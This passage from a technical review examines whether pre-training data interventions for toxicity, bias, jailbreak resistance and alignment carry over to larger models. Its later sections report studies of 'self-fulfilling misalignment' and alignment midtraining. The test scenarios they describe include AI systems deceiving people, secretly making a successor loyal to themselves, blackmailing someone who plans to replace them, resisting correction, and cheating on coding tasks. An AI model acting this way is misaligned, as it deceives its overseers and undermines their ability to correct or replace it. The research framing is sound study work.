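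There are only hints about how filtering works in larger models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a finding that one form of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of openly released models. It also says it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend could be U-shaped, with filtering becoming more effective up to some size and then less effective. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses, or work it out from related subjects. Mohri and colleagues found that quality filters seem to lose their benefit at very high compute, though the reasons may not apply here. Results up to 7 billion parameters show no reversal for subject filtering, but they don't rule one out at larger sizes. Rathi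 and Radford call for experiments on larger models to find out.

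## Do effects on toxicity and social bias carry over?

For social bias, one experiment suggests that an effect's direction carries over to larger models but its size does not. Replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones reduced measured bias in models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the larger models changed more. There is less evidence on toxicity. Researchers have changed the toxic part of the training text for models with 124 million, 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, but with different interventions and tests. Their results also show that cleaner data can produce a less toxic base model but a more toxic model after post-training, a problem unrelated to model size.

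### Labelling toxic text instead of removing it

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 small on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile. They compared ordinary pre-training with five methods that use a toxicity score for each sentence. The five included filtering, which dropped the most toxic documents and repeated the rest to keep the training length the same; unlikelihood training, which lowered the probability of the tokens in toxic sentences; and two reinforcement learning methods, which gave toxic sentences less weight. They tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each method, so a shared learning rate can't explain the differences between methods.

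Conditional training, which keeps the toxic text but labels it, did best overall. A classifier scores each sentence, and software puts a "good" marker before sentences that pass a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model then trains on the labelled text in the usual way. To get clean output, the developer starts the model's text with the "good" marker.

This works because the model learns to write differently after each marker. Its overall chance of writing a toxic sentence is

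$$p(\text{toxic}) = p(\text{good})\,p(\text{toxic}\mid\text{good}) + p(\text{bad})\,p(\text{toxic}\mid\text{bad})$$

Suppose that 3% of the sentences in a corpus are toxic, and that the classifier marks 4% as bad, including most of the toxic ones (2.8% of the corpus). An ordinary model that imitates the corpus writes a toxic sentence 3% of the time. After the "good" marker, the rate is only about 0.2%, because the 96% of the corpus marked as good contains only the toxic sentences that the classifier missed, which make up 0.2% of the corpus.

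In the real experiment, 4,096 unprompted samples had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 with ordinary pre-training and 0.0011 with conditional training, about 13 times lower. The score was still falling at the end of training with both conditional training and filtering.

Conditional training did little harm to capability. It gave slightly higher accuracy on LAMBADA than ordinary pre-training, while the other four methods lowered it. The team also fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, where conditional training came closest to the ordinary model's scores and filtering came second.

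The same classifier labelled the training text and scored the output. Any kind of toxicity it misses would go unlabelled in training and uncounted in the test, so the 13-fold reduction probably overstates the real effect. A second classifier, or human raters, would give a fairer estimate.

The ranking of methods also depended on the test. Korbak and colleagues used another language model to search, over ten rounds, for prompts that would provoke toxic replies. Conditional training still did far better than ordinary pre-training, but unlikelihood training resisted these prompts best by a wide margin, though its accuracy on LAMBADA was very low. Every model's replies became more toxic as the search went on, with no clear limit.

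### The same idea in larger models

Korbak's team trained only one size of model, so their experiment cannot show whether the result carries over. They do mention one encouraging sign, which is that Google's developers put similar markers in a fraction of the pre-training data for PaLM 2, a commercial model, and got good results on toxicity.

A related method has a test at 1 billion parameters. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, proposed labelling the training text either with a numerical toxicity score or with a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post". In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li and colleagues compared both versions with a model trained on clean, unlabelled text. They used 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. ToxiGen contains statements about 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts contains sentence openings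 that tend to draw toxic continuations from GPT-2. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100:

| Training text | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, unlabelled | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Labelled with a score | 22.0 | 28.3 | 2.71 |
| Labelled with a sentence | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |

Labelling helped on both collections, but only slightly on RealToxicityPrompts. It also raised the loss by more than 0.1 nats, which Li and colleagues attribute to the artificial text in the corpus. Korbak's version adds less artificial text, with a single marker per sentence, so it might raise the loss less.

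*Safety Pretraining* used labels, along with several other interventions, to train models with 1.7 billion parameters. Maini and colleagues rated web text for safety from 0 (safest) to 5. Besides rewriting text and adding warning tags, as described earlier, they turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which one speaker politely refuses a request. They also rewrote these conversations as "moral education" articles that explain why the behaviour is wrong.

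Their main measure was not toxicity but the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. For the base models, the team rewrote the requests as text to be continued. The full set of interventions cut the rate from 44% to 11%. After post-training that included examples of refusals, all the models seemed about equally safe. The team then fine-tuned them on harmless maths problems, which can weaken safety training, and the differences reappeared:

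| Pre-training text | Attack success rate after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated safest | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education added | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags added | About 8% |

The gain from each row depends on the rows before it, so the table doesn't show that moral education alone would cut the rate by 5 points. The refusals also closely resemble the behaviour under test.

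One of Korbak's findings seems to hold in direction at 1.7 billion parameters. At 124 million, labels worked better when they were used throughout pre-training than when they were added later. In a test on leaks of personal information, the score rose from 0.0013 with labels from the start to 0.0018 with labels only in the second half of training, and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth. At 1.7 billion, the attack success rate was about 30% when the tags were used only in fine-tuning, compared with about 8% when they were in the pre-training text.

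Filtering made Korbak's models less toxic but raised the attack success rate in *Safety Pretraining* by 5 points. The two studies differ in model size, filter, test and use of post-training, so model size may not explain the different results.

### Swapping pronouns at four sizes

Few studies have repeated one bias intervention at several sizes. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) did so with models of 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 300 billion tokens. They went back to a checkpoint and repeated the last 7% of training (21 billion tokens) with the same documents in the same order, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried changing the last 21%.

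The design has two strengths. The treated and untreated models share all of their earlier training, which removes much of the usual variation between runs. Models of every size also trained on the same number of altered tokens.

The team used two tests of gender bias. In their version of WinoBias, each prompt contains a sentence with two occupations and a question about whether "him" or "her" could replace one of them. The score is the share of questions on which the model prefers the stereotyped pronoun, so 50% means no bias. CrowS-Pairs uses the kind of paired sentences described earlier.

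| Model size | Stereotyped answers on WinoBias | Gender bias on CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | Fell | Fell, but less than in larger models |
| 410 million | Fell | Fell |
| 1.4 billion | Fell with both amounts of altered text | Fell with both amounts of altered text |
| 6.9 billion | Fell from above 50% to below it | Fell, with one of the clearer reductions |

Capability, measured by accuracy on LAMBADA, fell only slightly at every model size. The smallest model's accuracy had little room to fall, however, since its normal score was about 19%, compared with 69% for the largest.

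The effect therefore kept the same direction across a hundredfold range of model sizes, but grew with model size. A developer trying to remove a bias could end up creating the opposite one. If they used a small model to find the number of swapped pronouns that brings the WinoBias score to exactly 50%, the same number could push a large model well past 50%, as happened at 6.9 billion parameters.

Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more because they learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns. A small model's score could also improve simply because the model always answers "her". If "her" is the stereotyped answer to half of the questions, such a model scores 50% and appears unbiased. Training on text with almost no masculine pronouns could easily push a weak model towards that answer. Reporting the "him" and "her" questions separately would reveal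 this. The largest model scored below 50%, which always answering "her" would not explain, so something more must have changed in that model.

The two tests also disagree about how bias varied with model size before the intervention. Larger models were more biased on CrowS-Pairs, but the team reads its WinoBias results as a sign that larger models are less prone to stereotypes. CrowS-Pairs scores moved up and down during training, and the team could not tell whether the bias was really changing or the test was unreliable. Such scores were later found to vary widely between seeds, which makes an unreliable test the more likely explanation. The intervention's effect had the same direction at four model sizes, which is better evidence than any single score.

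### Why a base-model result can mislead

The main experiment by Li and colleagues is the strongest evidence that toxicity tests need post-training. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4, which is fairly clean, plus varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan, which made up 0% to 25% of the corpus. They trained two models with different random seeds on each mixture, then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

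One was simply a prompt asking for respectful text. Another was steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and shifts the activity away from it as the model writes. The team also used fine-tuning on example conversations and DPO, a form of post-training on pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% toxic text:

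| Treatment after pre-training | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

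With no treatment, the model trained on toxic text is worse on both tests. With any of the treatments, it is better on both.

A developer who has the corpus with 10% toxic text might want to test a filter that removes that text. If they compare only the base models on RealToxicityPrompts, the filter lowers toxicity by about a third, from 46.1 to 31.2, so they would probably adopt it. If they first apply DPO to both models, the filter raises toxicity from 13.0 to 29.7. Comparing only the base models would therefore have led them to the wrong corpus even for a model of the same size, and testing a larger base model might have led to the same mistake.

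The developer can detect this without training a model, since adding a prompt was enough to reverse the order on both tests.

### How toxic text could make toxicity easier to remove

Li and colleagues explain the result by the way a network represents concepts. A network tends to represent a concept as a direction in its internal activity, and it has to fit in more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. The team measures a concept's "entanglement" by its largest overlap with any other:

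$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with some harmless concept, pushing the activity 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 8 units along the harmless one. With an overlap of 0.4, the side effect is half as large.

The team tested this in a tiny transformer with four dimensions and 12 patterns to learn. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, its entanglement was high, and adding more examples sharply reduced it. In the 1-billion-parameter models, training on 4chan also let simple classifiers detect toxicity somewhat more accurately from the models' internal activity.

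If this explanation is right, the benefit could depend on model size. For N concepts in M dimensions, the largest overlap can't be lower than

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)\,M}}$$

In the tiny transformer, this limit is 0.43. When there are far more concepts than dimensions, the limit is close to 1/√M, where M is the number of dimensions. That is about 0.036 for GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, and 0.016 for a model with 4,096. A larger model has more room to keep toxicity separate from other concepts, so it might need less toxic text to do so. But real models don't spread their concepts evenly, and the team left the role of model size to future work.

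There are other reasons not to add 4chan to a large corpus on this evidence. The benefit under steering peaked at 10% toxic text and then shrank, and the best share could be different at another scale. Strong steering also did more damage to the model trained on toxic text, raising its loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. It is fairer to compare the model trained on toxic text under weak steering with the clean model under medium steering, because their losses were similar (2.65 and 2.72). Their scores on RealToxicityPrompts were nearly equal (20.1 and 20.4), but the model trained on toxic text was still much less toxic on ToxiGen (16.3 compared with 28.3).

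The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. Under strong steering, optimised attack prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model trained on toxic text and 46% against the clean one. With 200 prompts, that gap is only about 1.5 standard errors.

The earlier paper *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found a similar trade-off without steering. Filtering out toxic text made a model less likely to write toxic text but also worse at recognising it. The filter also lowered performance on most kinds of question answering. Fine-tuning reduced the effects of such data choices but did not eliminate them. A developer might therefore filter out toxic text for a chatbot but keep it for a content moderation tool. A test that measures only toxic output would mislead the developer of the moderation tool.

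The results on filtering now look less contradictory:

| Study | Model size | Effect of cleaner data before post-training | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | 124 million | Less toxic | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues | 1 billion | Less toxic | More toxic |
| Maini and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Not tested separately | Complies with more harmful requests |

Whether a model is tested before or after post-training explains the pattern at least as well as model size does. To separate the two, someone would need to train GPT-2 small on Li's mixtures and apply the same post-training. If the order reversed there too, tests on small models that include post-training would look much more trustworthy for toxicity. O'Brien's team found no such reversal when they filtered out dangerous knowledge.

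### When should safety data enter training?

The result of a safety intervention can also depend on when it starts and how the finished model generates text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced the interventions from *Safety Pretraining* after 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of a 600-billion-token run. Before the interventions started, each model trained only on text rated safe, so a start at 100% means the model trained on such text throughout. All the models had 1.7 billion parameters.

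The team generated text in two ways. Ordinary sampling picks each token at random from the ten most probable, giving more probable tokens a higher chance. SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations and repeatedly discards the half that the model considers most likely to lead to the warning tag. The best starting point differed between them:

| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
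|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After maths fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Optimised attack prompts | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four. (The study had no model trained on unfiltered text, so this doesn't show that filtering is worse than doing nothing.)

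Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam benefits from an early start because it relies on a strong association between the tag and harmful text, which builds up throughout training. In support of this, simple classifiers separated safe from harmful text most easily in the models trained with tags from the beginning. The team speculates that, for ordinary sampling, a model should learn language in general before it learns about safety.

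A later start also means less safety data. Starting at 20% leaves 480 billion tokens of training with the interventions, and starting at 60% leaves 240 billion. The team points out that more such training did not consistently make models safer, so the amount can't be the whole explanation. A better test would give every model the same number of safety documents and change only when they appear in training.

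Starting early did not clearly harm capability. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2%, 36.7%, 35.6% and 36.1% for starts at 0%, 20%, 60% and 100%. Most of these gaps are small enough to be noise, and CommonsenseQA adds little information because all four models scored close to the 20% expected from guessing. The clearest difference is on TriviaQA, where accuracy was 12.7% with a start at 0% and 6.0% with safe text throughout. The rewritten documents may preserve facts that a filter would have removed.

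These results don't conflict with the finding that late filtering removes much less medical knowledge, because the timing study filtered from the start and only added the rewritten, refusing and tagged text later. Nobody has yet shown that the best starting point is the same in a small model as in a large one. A team that runs the small test should at least generate text the same way the finished product will, because changing the generation method changed which starting point did best.

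### Detoxifying finished models

Studies of further training cover larger models, but instead of changing the pre-training data, they take a finished model and train it on text meant to make it less toxic.

*UniDetox* (2025) is an encouraging example of using a small model to detoxify larger ones. It used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) to produce detoxifying text, then trained three models of about 7 billion parameters on that text without adjusting the settings for each one. This reduced toxicity more than the competing methods did in all three models. However, ordinary text sampled from GPT-2 XL also made the other models less toxic, so part of the benefit may come from training on GPT-2's output in general. An arm trained on neutral text can separate out this kind of effect.

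The best amount of detoxifying data may still depend on model size. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) found that adding more of it especially helped larger models. Someone who tests only a small model could therefore wrongly conclude that extra data is hardly worth producing for a larger one.

*Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (2022), by Wang, Ping and colleagues, covers the widest range of sizes, from 126 million to 530 billion parameters. The study further trained models that were already pre-trained, so it can't show whether filtering the pre-training text would have the same effect across that range. Further training has to overcome what a model has already learned, and Korbak's team cites several studies in which larger models were more resistant to forgetting their training data. An amount of detoxifying text that is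 enough for GPT-2 small may therefore be too little for a model a thousand times its size.

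## Do effects on how a model behaves as an AI assistant carry over?

Some effects carried over in one study that used the same recipe to train models with 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. Both models became better at following a set of written principles and at resisting prompts designed to trick them, but only the larger one made clearly better choices in moral dilemmas that the added text had not covered. Other researchers added text about AI systems late in the training of much larger models and found little effect on realistic tests.

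### Documents about AI systems at 6.9 billion parameters

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that lie, seek power or resist being shut down. Tice and colleagues asked whether a model trained on such text learns to expect AI assistants to behave this way, and then does so itself when acting as one. They call this "self-fulfilling misalignment", where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a system's developers intended.

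The team compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the team used a blocklist to remove discussion of AI and of sinister intelligent machines, about 9.3% of the pre-training data, and repeated some of the remaining text to fill the gap. The other two trained on the full web text plus about 1% machine-written documents in which AI systems face high-stakes situations. The AI systems choose the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

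The test has 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the current system's goals. For 2,671 of the questions, the team generated an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind per question, describing similar situations. It wrote none for the other 1,503, which it held out to see whether the effect would generalise. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The post-trained models had an instruction describing them as helpful, honest and harmless.

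| Training text | Base model, questions with matching documents | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, questions with matching documents | After post-training, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

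Adding aligned documents worked much better than filtering, and the benefit extended to the held-out questions. After both models received the same post-training, the gap between the unfiltered model and the one with aligned documents narrowed from about 36 points to about 24.

The misaligned documents made the base model slightly worse on the matching questions, but after post-training that model did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues compare this with Li's results on toxic text, where testing only the base models would also have shown the effect in the wrong direction.

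### What the 45% and the 9% can support

Guessing between two options would give 50%, which is close to both the unfiltered base model's 45% and the 51% of the model trained with misaligned documents. The 45% could mean that the model expects AI systems to misbehave nearly half the time, or that it often cannot tell the two actions apart. The 9% is easier to interpret, because a model has to distinguish the two actions to avoid one so consistently.

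Tice and colleagues trained each model with only one seed. Their error bars measure how much the score varies across eight versions of the prompt, not across training runs. The 36-point gap is probably too large to be due to the choice of seed. The 6-point rise with misaligned documents is less certain, although adding the same kind of documents later in training produced much larger rises.

The effect on general capability is also uncertain. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the post-trained model with aligned documents scored 45%, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model. Most of the drop came from ARC-Easy, which fell from 85% to 74%, and PIQA, which fell from 66% to 55%. But PIQA also fell to 54% with the misaligned documents, so the aligned content is unlikely to have caused that drop. When the team combined aligned documents with filtering, PIQA stayed at 66% and ARC-Easy was 84%, but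 the maths score fell. Because the drops were inconsistent across models, they may largely reflect chance.

The study had no arm with neutral machine-written text, but the two sets of documents partly serve as controls for each other because they have the same formats and subjects and differ in what the AI systems in them choose. One set gave 51% and the other 9%, so the content must matter for this test.

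It is less clear how far the effect extends beyond the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both the held-out questions and the others, all in the same two-option format. On a separate personality questionnaire, the aligned documents lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but hardly changed ordinary traits such as extraversion, and post-training removed most of the differences. The team also tried stories with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but these raised test scores much less than the documents about high-stakes decisions did.

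A model trained without the added documents can also do well on the same questions. OLMo 2 7B, an openly released model of about the same size, chose the misaligned action 8% of the time with the same instruction. Adding the documents could have little benefit for a developer whose usual training already gives a similar result.

### Is the last tenth of training enough?

Tice and colleagues claim that most of the benefit comes from adding the documents in the last 10% of base-model training. They tested this with two more versions. In one, the documents appeared only during midtraining. In the other, they trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from the documents.

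| When the aligned documents appear | Tokens of documents | Base model | After post-training, no description of the assistant | After post-training, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Extra stage at the end | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% | 9% |

(All figures are misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents.)

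In the base models, the later the documents came, the better they worked. After post-training, midtraining alone gave 81% of the full benefit when the instruction described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, but only 49% when it gave no description. On the held-out questions, the figures were 74% and 39%. The short extra stage gave at least 90% of the full benefit on the matching questions with either instruction.

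If this holds in general, a developer may not need a small proxy for this kind of intervention. They could take the target's base model, add the documents at the end of its pre-training, and test the effect on that model directly. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, a billion extra tokens would take about 36 chip-hours, or a little over $100 at the price used earlier, not counting post-training.

However, the documents' lead over ordinary training may depend on how closely they match the test, and text seen just before the end of training may have an advantage that later training gradually removes. A study that added a different kind of text found that starting early mattered much more.

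### One recipe at 1.7 and 3 billion parameters

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) inserted short comments into about 10% of the pre-training documents. In each comment, which averages 53 tokens, a fictional speaker with consistent values, or "persona", reacts to the preceding text. A language model wrote the comments from a "constitution", a list of 35 principles on topics such as honesty, privacy and harm. A special token marks the start of each comment and, later, the assistant's turn in conversations.

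Post-training then teaches the model to answer users in the persona's voice. The researchers call this step "persona binding" because it is meant to attach the assistant to the persona the model learned in pre-training.

They trained five versions at each size. One had no comments, one trained without harmful documents, and the other three had comments throughout pre-training, only in midtraining, or in both stages. All five versions received the same post-training. The three main tests were:

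- **constitution following**, in which the model chooses between four actions, only one of which fits the constitution;
- **AI risk**, in which an AI system faces a moral dilemma with two possible actions, and the score is the share of risky choices, such as deceiving someone;
- **jailbreak robustness**, which measures how often the model complies with harmful requests, many of them disguised or reworded to get past its refusals.

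The next table compares the version with comments throughout pre-training with the one that had none.

| Measure | 1.7B model, 100B tokens | 3B model, 500B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution following without comments | 26% | 55% |
| Constitution following with comments | 37% | 67% |
| Gain on the hardest third of those questions | About 6 points | About 18 points |
| Fall in risky choices on AI risk | 2.2 points | 18.2 points |
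| Gain in jailbreak robustness | Present | Present, about the same size |

The effects on constitution following and jailbreaks carried over in direction and roughly in size. A team that tested the comments at 1.7 billion parameters and judged them by their effect on AI risk would probably have dropped them.

Persona binding carried over only partly. To test it, Minder and colleagues replaced the persona's answers in post-training with ordinary answers to the same prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, jailbreaks then succeeded 35–44% of the time, up from 14–19%, and the models followed the constitution less. But this happened in all five versions, including the one trained without any comments, so much of the difference must come from the answers themselves. On AI risk, the choice of answers made little difference at this size. At 3 billion parameters, the benefit of early comments on AI risk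 appeared only when post-training used the persona's answers.

The advantage was also very small before post-training. Among the 3-billion-parameter base models, early comments improved the AI-risk score by only 2.8 points. Constitution following was 52.1% with early comments and 49.3% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tice and colleagues saw the opposite pattern, with a large effect in the base model that shrank with post-training. This is probably because Tice's documents describe situations close to those in the test, so the base model can apply them directly. Minder's comments teach a speaker's values, and the model has to learn that it is that speaker.

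The average also doesn't show a reversal in one category of the AI-risk test, "corrigibility failures", in which a system resists correction by humans. The 3-billion-parameter model with no comments did best in this category. A developer who cares most about keeping control of a system would want to look at it separately.

### Why did the AI-risk gain appear only in the larger model?

The larger model had only 1.8 times as many parameters as the smaller one but trained on five times as much text. About the same share of documents had comments, so the larger model trained on about 51 million comments instead of 10 million. The two models also have different architectures. Minder and colleagues say that the advantage grows with the "pretraining budget", which covers both parameters and tokens, but their experiments don't separate the effects of the two. If the gain depends on the number of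 comments, as with the poisoned documents described earlier, a small model with more training might have shown it.

Scores near chance are another possible explanation. On the constitution questions, the 1.7-billion-parameter model with no comments scored 26%, where guessing would score 25%. It's hard to measure a model's values from its answers when it interprets the scenarios so poorly. But early comments raised that score to 37%, so a baseline near chance doesn't hide every effect.

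On AI risk, the five smaller models made risky choices between 62.7% and 67.0% of the time. Guessing would give at least 50%, and more if both actions are risky in some dilemmas. But the models were not simply guessing, because their choices followed a similar pattern. When the researchers used each model's choices to rank 16 values, all five smaller models produced similar rankings, with learning near the top and privacy last, which random choices would not do. The 3-billion-parameter models without early comments also had similar rankings. The smaller models therefore had consistent preferences that the comments did not change.

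Those preferences might still be shallow if the models were only responding to appealing words such as "learn" or "innovative". A missing ability of this kind seems more likely than a floor effect, but the published results don't show which explanation is right.

Noise is a less convincing explanation for the 18-point gain. The five versions at 1.7 billion parameters differ by at most 4.3 points, including any noise from their separate training and post-training, so noise would have to be several times larger at 3 billion parameters to produce the gain. The 2.2-point gain at the smaller size falls within that spread and can't be distinguished from zero. However, each version was trained only once, and the published confidence intervals leave out variation between seeds. The version with comments in both stages also improved on AI risk, but it isn't an independent repeat because it started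 from a checkpoint of the version with comments throughout.

Noise is a bigger concern for the hardest constitution questions. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version with comments throughout scored 35%, but the version with comments in both stages scored no more than 29%, which is close to chance, even though it trained on the same early comments. The gain of about 6 points at that size therefore appeared in only one of the two models that should have shown it.

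A fairly cheap experiment could separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training. Minder and colleagues released checkpoints from their runs, and they kept the learning rate constant until the last tenth of training. Someone could take the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints saved after about 90 billion tokens, train them on another 10 billion while lowering the learning rate, and apply the same post-training. At the speed the team reports, the extra training would take about 126 chip-hours per version, or roughly $750 in total for the versions with and without comments. A gain near 18 points would suggest that the cause is model size or architecture, and a gain near 2 points would suggest that it is the amount of training.

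The team also used the smaller size to compare several designs for the comments. Third-person comments and plain summaries of the document did little to improve constitution following, which suggests that the first-person voice matters. Comments written as reasons for refusing gave a better AI-risk score than the standard design. This ranking is weak evidence about larger models, because the standard design's effect on AI risk had barely appeared at this size.

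### The disagreement about midtraining

At 3 billion parameters, adding the comments only in midtraining gave no improvement on AI risk and very little on constitution following. For jailbreaks, it worked as well as starting early, or better. Minder and colleagues trained the early and late versions on exactly the same comments, so these differences did not arise because the late version saw fewer of them.

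Tice and colleagues, by contrast, got a large improvement from midtraining alone. Their questions resemble their added documents, whereas Minder's dilemmas came from an existing benchmark that the comments did not target. One possible explanation for both results is that late training is enough to teach a model what to do in familiar situations, but changing its choices in unfamiliar ones takes longer. The studies also used different models, text and post-training, which could also explain the difference. If the first explanation is right, late interventions in larger models should do well on questions like the training documents and poorly on others. Two studies provide some evidence on this.

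### Tice's documents in a larger reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment with Tice's own documents. The researchers used a model similar in size to o4-mini, a commercial model that reasons in writing before it answers. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents, another on the same amount of the misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three copies then received the same reasoning training on subjects such as maths and coding. They left out safety training because it could have hidden or distorted the documents' effect.

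On Tice's questions, the copy trained on aligned documents chose the aligned action most often and the copy trained on misaligned documents chose it least often, as expected. The direction of the effect therefore carried over, but the gaps between the three copies were smaller than those between Tice's models, especially on the held-out questions. All three copies also chose the aligned action much more often than Tice's models did, which left less room for improvement.

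The order did not hold on other tests. The team ran seven evaluations in a chat setting, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations likely to provoke deception and one in which the model could blackmail a person who planned to replace it. The copies with aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on five of the seven. The aligned documents gave a better result on blackmail, and the misaligned ones did so on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing.

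Both copies did at least as well as the one with no extra documents on all seven. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI alignment may matter more than how the AI systems in them behave. Without the copy trained on documents about misaligned AI, the team could easily have credited the improvement to the examples of good behavior. Another copy trained on neutral documents would have shown whether the subject itself mattered.

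The team also tested the copies as agents, which take a series of actions with tools. Some tasks gave them a chance to break rules secretly, and others were coding problems that they could solve only by cheating. Averaged over these tasks, the three copies did not differ significantly.

These results agree with those of Tice and colleagues on questions close to the documents, but they cast doubt on the effect's practical value. They don't isolate the effect of scale, because the post-training was also different and the models reasoned before answering. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may be too few and that intervening earlier might make the effect last longer.

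### How easily later training overrides the documents

Real post-training data contain mistakes and mixed signals. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied how these affect a motivation that a model learned from documents. Their main models had 12 billion to 110 billion parameters.

The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes clerks who follow a charter of fair rules, and the other describes clerks who choose the cheapest crew. After midtraining each model on one set, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 example decisions. The fair choice was always also the cheapest, so the examples were consistent with either motive. They then tested the models on cases where the two choices differ.

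With these neutral examples, the 110-billion-parameter model followed the charter 90% of the time after training on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after training on the other documents. But when the team changed 2% of the examples to favour the cheap choice, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter only 13% of the time. That 2% was 164 examples, while midtraining had used 190 million tokens. The model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation, so a developer who only asked it about its values would not have noticed the change.

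The team also checked whether models would apply rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. The charter documents raised use of these rules from 19% to 53% in the 110-billion-parameter model, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter one. The gains were smaller when the documents described the rules without showing anyone applying them. In a second setting, based on an invented version of Python, fine-tuning on some of the rules made models of every size less likely to apply the others.

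Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In a 26-billion-parameter model, the charter documents increased charter-following by 34% after ordinary fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

The effect seemed less fragile in Tice's post-trained models, which kept much of their improvement. Most of Tice's safety examples in post-training covered topics such as toxicity and dangerous requests, so they may have contained little that directly contradicted the documents. Baines and colleagues deliberately supplied a contradiction, and their experiment suggests that a small test with clean post-training data will overstate how well the effect survives in a product.

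They also cite more favourable work by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that training on documents about a constitution improved behaviour on agentic tests that the training had not covered, and that the improvement could last through reinforcement learning. The negative results may therefore depend on the kind of document, the post-training or both. Most of Baines's results come from a single seed. Baines's team and OpenAI both intervened only late in training, so neither study tests whether text spread throughout pre-training would have a more lasting effect.

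### Should larger models respond more or less?

Larger models might respond more to changes in pre-training data if they can infer general principles from examples that a small model treats as separate facts. Minder and colleagues hold a version of this view, arguing from the two model sizes they tested that small experiments may underestimate the benefit, especially on unfamiliar tests. Tice and colleagues cite work by Ji and colleagues suggesting that the influence of pre-training grows with model size and the amount of data, but they say the effect of scale on interventions like theirs is unknown. They also suggest that their stories about kind AI characters may have failed because 6.9-billion-parameter models could not apply the lesson to high-stakes decisions.

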